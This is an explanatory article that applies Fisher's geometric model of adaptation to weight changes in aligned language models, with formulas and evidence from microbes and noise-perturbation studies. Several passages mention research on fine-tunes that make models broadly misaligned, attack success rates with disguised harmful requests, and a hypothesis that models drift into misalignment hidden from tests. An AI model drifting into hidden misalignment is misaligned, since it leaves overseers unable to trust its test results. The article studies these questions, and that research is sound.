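# Fisher's Geometric Model Applied to Changes in Aligned Language Models

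## Fisher's model and its translation to language models

Fisher's geometric model is a mathematical model of how organisms adapt, published by the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). It represents an organism as a point in a space whose axes are its traits, and a mutation as a step from that point in a random direction. The model gives the probability that the step brings the organism closer to the best combination of traits. For an organism already well adapted, that probability is low unless the step is very small.

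Fisher's geometry isn't specific to living things. It could also apply to aligned language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they too have many adjustable features and a target they are already close to. Developers train these models to behave in a particular way, and then developers, customers and hobbyists change them further to add skills or blend one model with another. The question is whether changes to a well-aligned model degrade it more often than they improve it.

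### Fisher's argument

Fisher's model represents an organism with n traits (body size, beak length, beak depth and so on) as a point A in a space with one axis per trait. The trait values that would best suit the organism's environment form another point O, the optimum, at a distance d from A. Fisher assumed that how well adapted an organism is depends only on its distance from O. Points inside the sphere centered on O that passes through A represent better-adapted organisms than the present one, and points outside it represent worse-adapted ones.

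A mutation moves the organism a distance r from A, in a direction that doesn't depend on where O lies. If r is tiny, the surface of the sphere is nearly flat at that scale, and about half of all directions lead inside. As r grows, the surface curves away and a larger share of directions end outside. Beyond r = 2d no direction helps, because even a step aimed straight at O passes through the sphere and ends outside it.

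A mutation is much less likely to be beneficial when the organism has more traits. Only movement along the line from A to O can bring the organism closer to O, and in a space of many dimensions a random step is nearly perpendicular to that line. According to *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016), a mutation much longer than roughly d/√n has little chance of being beneficial, and for large n that chance depends only on the ratio x = r√n/(2d).

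Fisher illustrated his model with a microscope in focus. If someone blindly shifts or twists each lens and alters the curvature or polish of the glass, large changes will almost certainly blur the image. Changes much smaller than any the maker or operator ever makes have an almost exactly even chance of sharpening it. Later retellings replace the lenses with knobs that someone turns at random, all at once, and the more knobs the instrument has, the less likely the image is to improve.

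Fisher's argument contributed to a dispute about the size of evolutionary steps. Darwin held that adaptation was gradual. William Bateson and Hugo de Vries argued that hereditary variations were discrete and large, according to *Novel Perspective of Hormesis in Evolution*. Fisher took the gradualist side, which Orr (2005), in *The genetic theory of adaptation*, calls the "micromutational" view. Orr counts Fisher's analysis as support for it.

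Later work kept Fisher's geometry but qualified his conclusion. Motoo Kimura pointed out that chance often eliminates small beneficial mutations before they can spread, which favours larger ones. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Allen Orr then showed that the mutations which become established are large while the organism is far from its optimum and get smaller as it approaches. Field data support Orr fairly well. *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution* reports that the measured effects of more than 3,000 genetic regions in plants and stickleback fish closely match the distribution he predicted.

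Fisher used the model only once. According to *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014), his description took no more than a page, and biologists seldom used the model until the 1990s, when experiments on microbes began to measure the effects of individual mutations.

### Weights, fine-tunes and merges

A language model is a large arithmetic procedure whose weights, usually billions of numbers, determine what it computes. Training first sets the weights so that the model predicts text well. Alignment training then adjusts the same weights so that the model's answers fit a description of how it should behave: useful, honest, and unwilling to help with serious harm. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can change them again.

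The most common way to change an aligned language model is a fine-tune, which is further training on new data such as legal documents or computer code. A full fine-tune can change every weight. A low-rank fine-tune (LoRA is the usual method) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to add to them. The rank is the number of independent directions the correction can have within each block of weights. Low-rank training is popular mainly because it needs less memory. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes fine-tunes of a 32-billion-parameter model at eighteen ranks from 2 to 512. It has no full fine-tune for comparison because that would have required too much memory.

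A merge combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, usually by averaging them, without new training data. The aim is a model with the skills of each parent. Merging often achieves this, and a merged model can outperform each of its parents.

Testers commonly measure a change's effect on safety by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. A lower rate means a safer model. Some of the requests are disguised to get around the model's training.

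### The translation

| Fisher's model | Aligned language model |
|---|---|
| Organism | Trained model |
| Trait | Behavioural dimension, such as readiness to refuse harmful requests |
| Mutation | Change to the weights: random noise, a fine-tune or a merge |
| Optimum | The behaviour that the alignment target describes |
| Fitness | Alignment score, a measure of closeness to that behaviour |

Random noise in the weights is the closest counterpart to a mutation. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes tests in which researchers randomly perturbed the weights of models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and found changes that raised task scores after only a few tries.

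"Fitness" is the entry most likely to mislead, because here it does not refer to reproduction. In ordinary biological use it means success in leaving descendants, and the obvious parallel would be how often people copy or download a model. But a fine-tune may be popular because its maker removed the refusals, and in the table's terms its fitness has then fallen. The translation borrows only the idea of adaptation, which Orr describes as movement towards the form that best fits the environment. Orr distinguishes this from selection, the spread of a gene, which can happen without improving the fit at all.

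Alignment scores are also imperfect measures of distance from the optimum. In Fisher's model, every trait has a best value, and an organism can fall above or below it. An attack success rate captures error in only one direction, so a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, gets a perfect score despite being far from what its developers wanted. Other scores have cut-offs; in the FAR.AI experiments, an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. A change that improves one score may therefore move the model away from the optimum, so a fair test of Fisher's prediction requires measuring several behaviours together.

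### What the translation assumes

In Fisher's model, an organism has a single optimum. An alignment target is a written description or a body of human judgements, and many different models may satisfy it. For example, two models could both meet the target while phrasing refusals differently or setting slightly different limits on medical advice. The optimum would then be a region, and a model well inside it could change in many ways without getting worse. Developers and users may also disagree about the target, so the same change could be an improvement under one description and a loss under another.

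The steps have no preferred direction. Tenaillon notes that in the standard model this amounts to universal pleiotropy, the assumption that every mutation affects all traits. Noise added evenly to the weights also has no preferred direction in weight space, though it may still shift some behaviours much more than others. Fine-tuning departs from the model because training data push the weights in a definite direction.

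The model assumes additivity in two places. First, the effects of successive mutations add on each trait, so an organism that starts at A and acquires two mutations ends up at A plus both steps. Fisher considered one step at a time and did not need this assumption, which Hwang and colleagues trace to later work. It matters for language models when someone merges two fine-tunes or applies one on top of another. Second, the traits contribute additively to the logarithm of fitness. A common form is W = exp(−d²/2), where d² is the sum of the squared shortfalls on all the traits, so the logarithm of fitness is a sum with one term for each trait. A given lapse in honesty then lowers the logarithm of fitness by the same amount whether or not the language model also helps with dangerous requests. This second assumption is convenient but doubtful for a system in which one failure can make another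 more dangerous.

Finally, the map from weights to behaviour must be smooth, so that a small change in the weights makes a small change in behaviour. Fisher's model starts with traits and leaves out how genes produce them. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, define that mapping as a relation in which one genotype can produce several phenotypes, depending partly on the environment. Language models fit this definition better than Fisher's single point, because the same weights behave differently under different instructions, and usually with some randomness in each answer. A model's position in trait space is therefore at best an average over many prompts.

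Some living systems also break these assumptions. *Nonlinear Fitness Landscape of a Molecular Pathway* reports a rugged landscape with strong interactions between traits, whereas the classical model assumes a smooth landscape and additive traits. It would not be unusual for a language model to break the assumptions too, but each broken assumption changes the geometric model's predictions.

### Earlier uses in machine learning

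The main precedent is *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023), which uses a descendant of Fisher's model, the mutational landscape model of John Gillespie and Allen Orr. That model describes an organism that was close to its best available form when its environment changed, so it begins its search from an already good position. Kucharavy et al. saw the same situation in transfer learning, such as fine-tuning, where a developer takes a network that performs well on one task and adapts it to another.

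They used the model to define a simple evolutionary algorithm, which adds random vectors to a network's parameters, measures the error each produces, and keeps the best without ever averaging them. They proved that with small steps, a smooth error surface and unlimited candidates, the chosen step converges on that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which follows the slope of the error downhill. Real searches have few candidates, and they calculated that above about 100 dimensions, a random vector has almost no chance of falling even within 30 degrees of the gradient step. They expected large networks to avoid this problem because many different directions are good enough. Their test on a network of 9,854 parameters supported this expectation. With 20 random candidates at each step, the network learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy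 in 800 steps.

Kucharavy and colleagues then tested something close to Fisher's question. They trained a network without some of the digits, introduced those digits later as the new task, and measured how random steps affected the network at different stages. The steps were about as large as the spread of the weights in each layer. About half of the directions improved the network at its random starting weights, while all of them made it worse at the trained optimum. At the start of transfer learning, the results agreed with the mutational landscape model, in which nearly all changes are harmful or neutral and a few help.

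The result at the optimum is nearly true by definition. The contrast with the other two stages is more informative, because it shows that the odds that a random step helps depend on the starting point, as Fisher's geometry requires. But the coordinates in this experiment are weights, not traits, and the score measures digit recognition. Even a language model with 0.5 billion parameters is about 50,000 times larger than the network tested.

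Steps that follow a slope can also overshoot. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) connects Fisher's condition to populations that climb towards a fitness peak. In its one-dimensional example, each step points at the optimum, but a step longer than d crosses it, and a step longer than 2d ends farther from it than it started.

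Nobody appears to have applied Fisher's geometric model directly to alignment. Its implications for aligned language models are inferred from biology and have to be tested with measurements made for other purposes. Recent alignment papers do use a different invention of Fisher's, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in each combination of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses it to identify the fine-tuning tasks that will damage safety. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), calculate the damage from a weight change δ as ½δᵀFδ, where F is that matrix for the aligned behaviour. This quantity can never be negative, so no change counts as an improvement. In the geometric model's terms, the calculation places the aligned model exactly at its optimum, with d = 0.

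The closest argument in alignment writing draws on thermodynamics. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed in 2025, on the forum LessWrong, that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good results on fixed and unreliable tests. They reason that alignment is a highly specific state, like the warmth of a pot in a cold room, and that haphazard changes lead to less specific states. Fisher's model has a similar feature, since far more of the space lies outside his sphere than inside it. But his model also accounts for the size of each change, and a small enough change has a nearly even chance of being an improvement. The comparison with heat has no equivalent to this.

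Clymer and colleagues raise a good objection to their own hypothesis, which is that misalignment hidden from every test is also a highly specific state. Drift towards it therefore needs a further cause, perhaps that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. Their small experiment was largely inconclusive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose during fine-tuning and then fell again. They concluded that the hypothesis was probably false for the language-model agents of the time, but left it open for more capable ones.

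## The probability that a random change is an improvement

Fisher's result follows from the law of cosines and the fact that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

### When a step helps

A step of length r takes an organism or model from A, at a distance d from the optimum O, to a new point A′. If θ is the angle at A between the step and the straight line to O, the law of cosines gives the new distance d′:

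d′² = d² + r² − 2dr cos θ

The squared distance has therefore changed by r² − 2dr cos θ. The cosine is 1 for a step straight at O, 0 for a step at right angles to that line and −1 for a step directly away. The step helps if the change is negative, which happens only when

cos θ > r/(2d)

*The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) states this condition in words: a mutation's relative beneficial effect must be larger than its total effect divided by twice the distance to the optimum.

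The share of random directions that meet this condition falls sharply as the number of dimensions grows. With d = 1 and r = 0.1, the cosine has to exceed 0.05, so a step is an improvement if it points within about 87 degrees of the direction to the optimum. In three dimensions, 47.5% of all directions qualify, compared with about 3 in 10 million in 10,000 dimensions.

### How random directions are distributed

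The difference comes from how cos θ behaves when the direction is random. Suppose one of the n axes points from A to O. For a step of length 1, cos θ is the step's coordinate on that axis. A random step is as likely to go forwards as backwards along this axis, so cos θ has mean 0. The squares of the n coordinates add to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/n. Therefore cos θ has variance 1/n and standard deviation 1/√n.

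In 100 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.1, and about two thirds of random directions lie within 6 degrees of perpendicular to the line to O. In 10,000 dimensions, about two thirds lie within 0.6 degrees. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) proves more generally that when the number of dimensions n is large, the angle between two random vectors differs from a right angle by at most a constant times √(log n/n), with high probability.

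For large n the cosine also follows a bell curve. The derivation in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes for a reading group, rescales it as y = √n cos θ, which is close to a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Multiplying both sides of the cosine condition by √n turns it into y > x, where x = r√n/(2d). The chance of improvement is then

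P ≈ 1 − Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This gives 50% at x = 0, 16% at x = 1, 2.3% at x = 2 and 0.13% at x = 3. Doubling the step, halving the distance and quadrupling the number of dimensions all double x, so they all have the same effect on the odds.

The steps need not all have the same length. Hwang and colleagues draw each trait's change separately from a normal distribution. The formula still holds for large n because the many small contributions to a step's length average out, so nearly all steps have almost the same length.

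### The exact formula

An exact answer exists for any number of dimensions from two upwards. Take all the points that a step of length r could reach, which form a sphere around A, and cut that sphere into thin bands according to their angle φ from the line to O. The size of each band is proportional to sinⁿ⁻²φ. The chance of improvement is the total size of the bands that meet the cosine condition divided by the total size of all the bands. Sellis and colleagues (2011), who used the model to study organisms with two copies of each gene, write this as

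P = ∫₀^α sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ ÷ ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ, with α = arccos(r/(2d))

The probability that a random change of size r is an improvement, starting at distance d from the optimum, approaches ½ as r approaches 0 and is 0 at r = 2d, in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions it is ½(1 − r/(2d)), the formula Fisher gave.

The same probability equals ½ I₁₋ₜ²((n−1)/2, ½), where t = r/(2d) and I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which statistical software can compute. This form comes from a paper on search systems, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which uses it to calculate how similar two unrelated texts look when each is represented as a vector of 768 numbers. More than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108. In Fisher's model, this means that a random step of 0.216d (t = 0.108) in 768 dimensions is an improvement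 less than once in 700 tries.

The normal approximation is poor in low dimensions. With d = 1 and r = 1, the exact chance of improvement in two dimensions is 33%, but the approximation gives 24%. This discrepancy mattered to Sellis and colleagues because they ran their simulations in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, the exact chance is 5.9% and the approximation gives 5.7%. Tenaillon gives the approximation for more than ten dimensions, and the simulations in the reading-group notes fit the bell curve very well from ten dimensions up.

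The approximation overstates the chance of improvement for very long steps. In ten dimensions with r = 1.5, it gives 0.9% when the true chance is 0.4%. It also gives a small positive chance beyond r = 2d, where improvement is impossible. In 100 dimensions or more, these errors affect only chances that are already close to zero.

### Worked examples

Only the ratio of r to the distance d matters, so d can serve as the unit of length. In the first five rows of the table, d = 1. In the last row, the organism or model is closer to the optimum.

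| Distance d | Dimensions n | Step r | x | Chance of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.6% |

A random step half as long as the distance to the optimum almost never helps in 100 dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, even a step of a tenth of the distance is practically certain to do harm. Any prediction for a language model therefore depends heavily on the effective dimension, which is the number of dimensions that matter.

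The second and last rows show the same change applied to two models, one five times closer to the optimum than the other. The change has almost a one in three chance of improving the farther model and less than a one in a hundred chance of improving the closer one. At the optimum (d = 0), a step of length r in any direction increases the squared distance by r², so every step makes the model worse.

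The examples keep the total length of the step fixed as dimensions are added, so each trait changes less. Hwang and colleagues report that the other convention, which fixes the typical change per trait, appears to have more empirical support in biology. If each trait shifts by about 0.01, then r is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 1 in 10,000, and x rises from 0.5 to 50. Under this convention, x grows in proportion to n instead of √n. Anyone comparing the odds for a simple system and a complex one has to state which quantity is fixed.

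### Random steps harm on average

Random changes increase the squared distance from the optimum on average, even when each has a 46% chance of being an improvement. A step of length r at distance d from the optimum changes the squared distance by r² − 2dr cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and the direction to the optimum. The average of cos θ over random directions is zero, so the average change is +r², at any distance from the optimum and in any number of dimensions. Over a long series of such changes, these average increases add up instead of cancelling out.

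A random step of a given size is less likely to be an improvement in a space of many dimensions, because nearly all of the step is at right angles to the line to O. Movement at right angles to this line always increases the distance from O. Movement along the line is as likely to be towards O as away from it, so on average it does not offset that increase.

When d = 1, n = 100 and r = 0.1, a random step raises the squared distance from 1 to 1.01 on average, because harmful steps are more common than helpful ones and have larger effects. About 31% of steps reduce the squared distance, by an average of 0.013, and the other 69% increase it, by an average of 0.020. When r = 0.02, 46% of steps are helpful and 54% are harmful, but the average harmful step still increases the squared distance by about 10% more than the average helpful step reduces it.

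Fisher similarly compared two imaginary kinds of selection, one that accumulates every improvement and one that accumulates every deterioration, and calculated how much more effective the destructive kind would be. It is 28% more effective at x = 0.1, more than three and a half times as effective at x = 0.5, 13 times at x = 1 and 236 times at x = 2. The chance of improvement falls much more slowly over the same range, from 46% to 2.3%, so the chance alone understates how unfavourable random changes are.

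These averages also give x a simple meaning. The effects of random steps have a mean of r² and a standard deviation of 2dr/√n, because the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√n and the formula multiplies it by 2dr. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

r² ÷ (2dr/√n) = r√n/(2d) = x

The quantity x is the average harm divided by the spread of effects. When x is small, the average harm is small compared with the spread, so nearly half of the bell curve lies on the helpful side of zero. As x grows, the average harm exceeds more of the variation, until hardly any steps help.

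As an organism moves closer to the optimum, the average harm from a mutation stays the same, but the spread of mutational effects narrows. Tenaillon describes the same pattern for the logarithm of fitness when W = exp(−d²/2). The mean effect of a mutation is −r²/2 at any distance from the optimum, while the variance grows with that distance. This implies that a stressful environment, which puts organisms farther from the optimum, should widen the range of mutational effects without changing their average, and Tenaillon cites some experimental support for this. Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026), in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, use the same distribution in a simulated organism with two modules, each a ten-dimensional Fisher model. As a module approaches its optimum, the spread shrinks and helpful mutations become rarer.

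The average harm from random changes to a language model can be hard to detect. At x = 0.1, the mean harm is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a tester would need about 400 random perturbations before the average harm was two standard errors above zero, even if the score had no measurement noise. A tester who tried 20 perturbations and found that nine improved the model would learn almost nothing about whether such changes are safe on average.

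The result also depends on the scale of the score. It holds for squared distance, and hence for the logarithm of fitness in the form above, but not for every score that gets worse with distance. The fitness W itself levels off near zero far from the optimum, so a very badly adapted organism has little fitness left to lose, and small random steps raise its average W when d² is greater than n. Attack success rates are also bounded. A model that already complies with 98% of harmful requests can get worse by at most two percentage points but better by up to 98, so random damage could easily lower its average rate. A well-aligned model is near the other end of the scale, with little room to improve and much more room to get worse.

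### Successive random changes

Each random step adds r² to the expected squared distance, whatever the starting point. After k independent random steps of the same length, the expected squared distance is therefore

d² + kr²

Adding up the steps first, as Hwang and colleagues do when they combine mutations, gives the same result. The squared distance is then the sum of the original d², the squared length of every step, a term for how each step lines up with the direction of the optimum, and a term for how the two steps in each pair line up with each other. If the directions are random and independent, the last two kinds of term average to zero. This calculation relies on the additivity assumption.

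The model drifts like a random walk, so after k steps of length r it is typically about r√k from where it began. After 100 steps, that is about ten step lengths. With d = 1 and r = 0.1, the expected squared distance from the optimum after 100 steps is 2, or a distance of about 1.4. If the steps differ in length, each adds the square of its own length to the expected squared distance, so a single step of 0.5 adds as much as 25 steps of 0.1.

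Making the steps smaller reduces the harm from each one but does not remove it. In 100 dimensions, 25 random steps of 0.02 have the same expected effect as one random step of 0.1, because 25 × 0.02² = 0.1². Each small step has close to a 46% chance of helping, but the chance that all 25 together leave the model better than it started is only about 31%. In general, the chance that k random steps produce a net improvement is about 1 − Φ(x√k), where x is the value for a single step from the starting point. For steps of 0.1, this chance falls from 31% after one step to 16% after four and below 1% after 25.

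As the model drifts away, d grows and x shrinks, so the next step is more likely to help. After those 100 steps of 0.1, the distance is about 1.4 and a further step has a 36% chance of helping, compared with 31% at the start. Its average harm is still r². A rising share of helpful changes can therefore be a sign that the model has deteriorated.

All this assumes that nobody discards the bad changes. Kimura's and Orr's results on which mutations spread assume instead that selection removes most harmful ones.

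Lineages of language models roughly resemble such a sequence, because anyone who fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model starts from its altered weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. The family descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members across five generations, though many were compressed copies rather than fine-tunes.

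If five fine-tunes in a row were random steps with r = 0.1, a model that began at d = 1 would end at an expected squared distance of 1.05, a barely noticeable deterioration. A better model that began at d = 0.2 would go from a squared distance of 0.04 to an expected 0.09, which puts it about one and a half times as far from the optimum as before. The expected increase is 0.05 for both models, but it is much larger relative to the better model's initial squared distance.

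The calculation requires earlier changes to persist through later ones. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) provides some evidence that they do. The researchers built 25 family trees by repeatedly fine-tuning three base models on up to seven tasks, then tried to infer which model came from which using only the probabilities that the models assigned to given answers. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and its descendants inherit much of this increase. When the method used the original training examples, it identified the correct parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models. This is good evidence that a parent's fine-tuning has lasting effects on the fit to training data, but a loss of safety might persist more or less strongly.

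The assumption of independent random directions is harder to defend, and it can be checked against family trees of models. If two fine-tunes of the same parent each take a step of length r in an independent random direction, the expected squared distance between them is 2r², while the squared distance from each to the parent is r². Siblings should therefore resemble each other less than they resemble their parent. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task, and found that siblings were on average more alike than parent and child. They concluded that the changes are fast and directed.

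Descriptive data are only indirect evidence about behaviour, and fine-tuned models may share a licence or a page template for reasons unrelated to their weights. But if the same pattern held in trait space with steps of equal length r, the average cosine between siblings' steps would be above ½, whereas random steps in many dimensions would have a cosine near 0. If successive steps in a lineage had an average cosine of ½ with one another, the expected squared displacement after five steps would be 15r², compared with 5r² for a random walk. Whether the model ended up closer to the optimum or farther from it would then depend mostly on the steps' shared direction.

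## Distance from the optimum

If Fisher's model is right, a mutation should help a badly adapted organism more often than a well-adapted one. Biologists have tested this by measuring the effects of new mutations in populations of the same species that differ in fitness.

### Tests in viruses and bacteria

In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) treated φX174, a virus that infects bacteria, with a chemical that causes mutations and carried only a few viruses over to each new culture. In populations of three or ten, chance outweighs selection and harmful mutations accumulate. After 90 transfers, all six populations of these sizes that came from a well-adapted ancestor had lost fitness. Of the four that came from poorly adapted ancestors, one had gained fitness, two had hardly changed and one had declined slightly. Fitness was settling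 at a low level instead of falling indefinitely.

Fisher's model predicts that beneficial mutations should become more common as fitness falls. To test this, Silander and colleagues compared 50 parents with 50 offspring after a single round of mutation, in three experiments with high-fitness viruses and three with low-fitness ones. The high- and low-fitness viruses differed about 300-fold in fitness. The estimated share of beneficial mutations was 16% in the low-fitness viruses and zero in the high-fitness ones. A separate estimate, based on the fitness level at which the smallest populations stopped declining, was about 18%.

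If all the mutations had the same length, 16% would correspond to x = 1 in Fisher's formula. The zero is less precise because, at the estimated mutation rate, 50 offspring carry only about 28 mutations in total. The experiment gives less support to another prediction of the model, that mutations vary more in their effects far from the optimum. The average effect was 0.40 in the low-fitness viruses and 0.29 in the high-fitness ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

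Poorly adapted bacteria also recover faster. In *Rates of Fitness Decline and Rebound Suggest Pervasive Epistasis*, Perfeito, Sousa and colleagues (2013) took 23 strains of *E. coli* that had accumulated mutations, with fitness between 0.77 and 0.99 of their ancestor's, and let them evolve in large populations for about 240 generations. On the fitted line, a strain that started at 0.77 gained about 0.18, and one that started at 0.99 gained nothing. Fisher's model reproduced this pattern. But selection acted throughout, so the result doesn't separate how often helpful mutations arise from how large their effects are and how well they spread.

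The longest record comes from a laboratory experiment that has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* growing on a limited supply of glucose for more than 75,000 generations. Couce, Limdi and colleagues, in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, inserted a piece of DNA at more than 100,000 different places in the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria. They then let the mutants compete and used sequencing to follow which ones spread. In one of the populations, they found the following:

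| Generation | Fitness gain since the start | Beneficial insertions | Harmful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| 2,000 | about 25% | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| 15,000 | about 50% | 3.2% | 19.6% |

A second population gave very similar results. In a separate experiment, 0.5% of insertions were clearly beneficial in bacteria from generation 50,000, compared with 0.9% in the ancestor.

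The fall in beneficial mutations fits Fisher's model, but the steady share of harmful ones does not fit its simplest form. In that form, every mutation either helps or harms, so a drop of 3.6 percentage points in the beneficial share should raise the harmful share by the same amount. In the bacteria, roughly three quarters of insertions had no measurable effect, and most of the mutations that stopped being beneficial joined this group.

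This may be partly because the mutations were insertions, which usually destroy the gene they land in. The harm from losing an essential gene probably has little to do with how close the organism is to its optimum. The average effect of an insertion also showed no systematic change over 50,000 generations, which does fit Fisher's model, where the average harm is the same at any distance. So the experiment is good evidence that improvements become scarcer as an organism adapts, but not that well-adapted organisms are more fragile. Likewise, a well-aligned language model could have fewer ways to improve without being more fragile.

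Only 5.9% of the mutations that helped the ancestor still helped after 2,000 generations. Couce and colleagues attribute this largely to redundancy, because many beneficial insertions disable the same process, and disabling it a second time adds no benefit. In Fisher's terms, a step that corrects a trait no longer helps once another step has corrected it.

### Random noise in language models

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured something close to Fisher's probability in language models. They used open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They made altered copies of each model by adding an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005, and scored each copy on a task. Their "solution density" is the share of copies that score at least a given margin above the original. With a margin of zero,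 it is the chance of improvement, except that ties count as successes.

The density rose with model size. None of 500 noisy copies of the smallest model matched the original on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and 8% did on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 64% matched the original on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown. The density also rose with size when Gan and Isola counted only copies that improved by five percentage points or more.

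Most of the improvements were narrow. Gan and Isola scored 500 noisy copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, chemistry and story ordering. Copies that did especially well on one task tended to do worse than the original on others. They measured this specialization as 1 minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on different tasks, which is near 0 when the same copies do well on every task and near 1 when success on one task doesn't predict success on another. The measure rose with model size.

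Some of the improvements were also only in formatting. In a test with the 3-billion-parameter model, Gan and Isola selected the 50 best of 3,000 noisy copies and had them vote on each GSM8K problem. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had the right answer in the wrong format, and the vote corrected only the format. On another 12.3%, the original got the answer wrong and the vote got it right. In Fisher's model, formatting is a trait like any other, and the original was far from the optimum on it.

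Gan and Isola also produced a case in which noise could not help. They trained small networks to continue simple curves such as straight lines and sine waves. A network trained on several types of curve was often unsure how to continue a straight line, and some noisy copies did better. A network trained only on straight lines continued them almost perfectly, and none of 1,000 noisy copies improved on it. Fisher's model predicts this "plateau" at d = 0, although a network that continues curves is much simpler than a language model.

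### Why better models have more improving neighbours

Fisher's model predicts that a better language model has fewer neighbours that improve on it, but Gan and Isola found that it has more. Fisher's model also limits the chance of improvement to one half, and both of Gan and Isola's figures for the largest language model are above that.

The share may exceed one half because of how Gan and Isola counted. Ties raise the share, and all 500 copies are compared with the same original score, so most copies would beat the original if it happened to do badly on those questions. The original may also sit in a dip, with higher scores in most directions. Gan and Isola describe the larger models as lying in a "valley" of accuracy. Fisher's model has a single smooth peak, so a real dip would contradict it.

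An obvious reply to the main conflict is that each task has its own optimum. Gan and Isola suggest something like this when they call the original a "jack of all trades". Suppose that k tasks have optima O₁ to Oₖ, and let M be the average of those points. For a model at A, the average squared distance to the optima is

|A − M|² + (the average squared distance from M to the optima)

Only the first part depends on where the model is, so the average over tasks behaves like a single optimum at M, even though M may not be the best point for any task. A model at M has d = 0 for the average, so every change makes it worse overall. It is still some distance from the optimum for each task, so a small random step has close to an even chance of helping with any one of them.

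This accounts well for the narrow gains. At M, any improvement on one task must come with losses on others, and for seven equally distant optima the average correlation between tasks would be −1/6. Gan and Isola's measure would then be 1.17, its maximum for seven tasks. Values up to 1 are weaker evidence, because imprecise test scores also reduce the correlation between tasks. If added noise hardly changes a large model's performance, the rankings could be mostly luck.

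Separate optima do not explain why the density rises with size on a single task. The original models' accuracy on GSM8K was 40% at 0.5 billion parameters, 59% at 1.5 billion and 80% at 3 billion. By this measure the larger models are closer to the GSM8K optimum, so fewer of their noisy copies should do better on the task.

Step size is a more likely explanation. Gan and Isola used the same amount of noise per weight at every model size, but equal noise in the weights need not produce equal changes in behaviour. If the noise changes a small model's behaviour much more than a large one's, r is larger for the small model, and x can be larger too, even though d is also larger. The geometric model gives a density of zero for any step longer than 2d. Results from a single noise level therefore cannot separate the effects of distance and step size.

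In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, setting the noise for each model according to how far the noise moved its internal activity. At each noise level, they drew 300 copies, kept the 20 that did best on 32 GSM8K problems, and tested those 20 on 64 new problems. A copy counted as an expert if it still beat the original by at least ten percentage points on the new problems and wrote fluently.

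The share of experts did not rise steadily with model size. It was 87% for models with 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, 12% for one with 27 billion, and at most 3% for ten of the 18 models. This suggests that much of the rise in Gan and Isola's results came from the fixed noise level. The comparison is imperfect because Gröger and colleagues measured only the best copies and required a large gain. A model that already has a high score has little room to improve by that much.

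### The width of the target

Gröger and colleagues found that they could adapt a model to a task by adding one fixed list of numbers per layer to its internal activity, whatever the input. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, almost exactly as much as a low-rank fine-tune did. They conclude that the original model already has most of the ability it needs, and that adaptation moves it into a state in which it uses that ability. On their account, a noisy copy becomes an expert when the noise happens to push it into such a state.

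The chance that noise produces an expert should depend on the size of the region of suitable states. To measure that size, Gröger and colleagues trained models to show nine behaviours, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate or copying the input. They then strengthened, weakened and rotated each learned change to see how far it could be altered and still keep half its effect. Adding noise produced no experts for the quarter of model–behaviour pairs with the narrowest regions, but it produced some for 17% of the pairs in the quarter with the widest.

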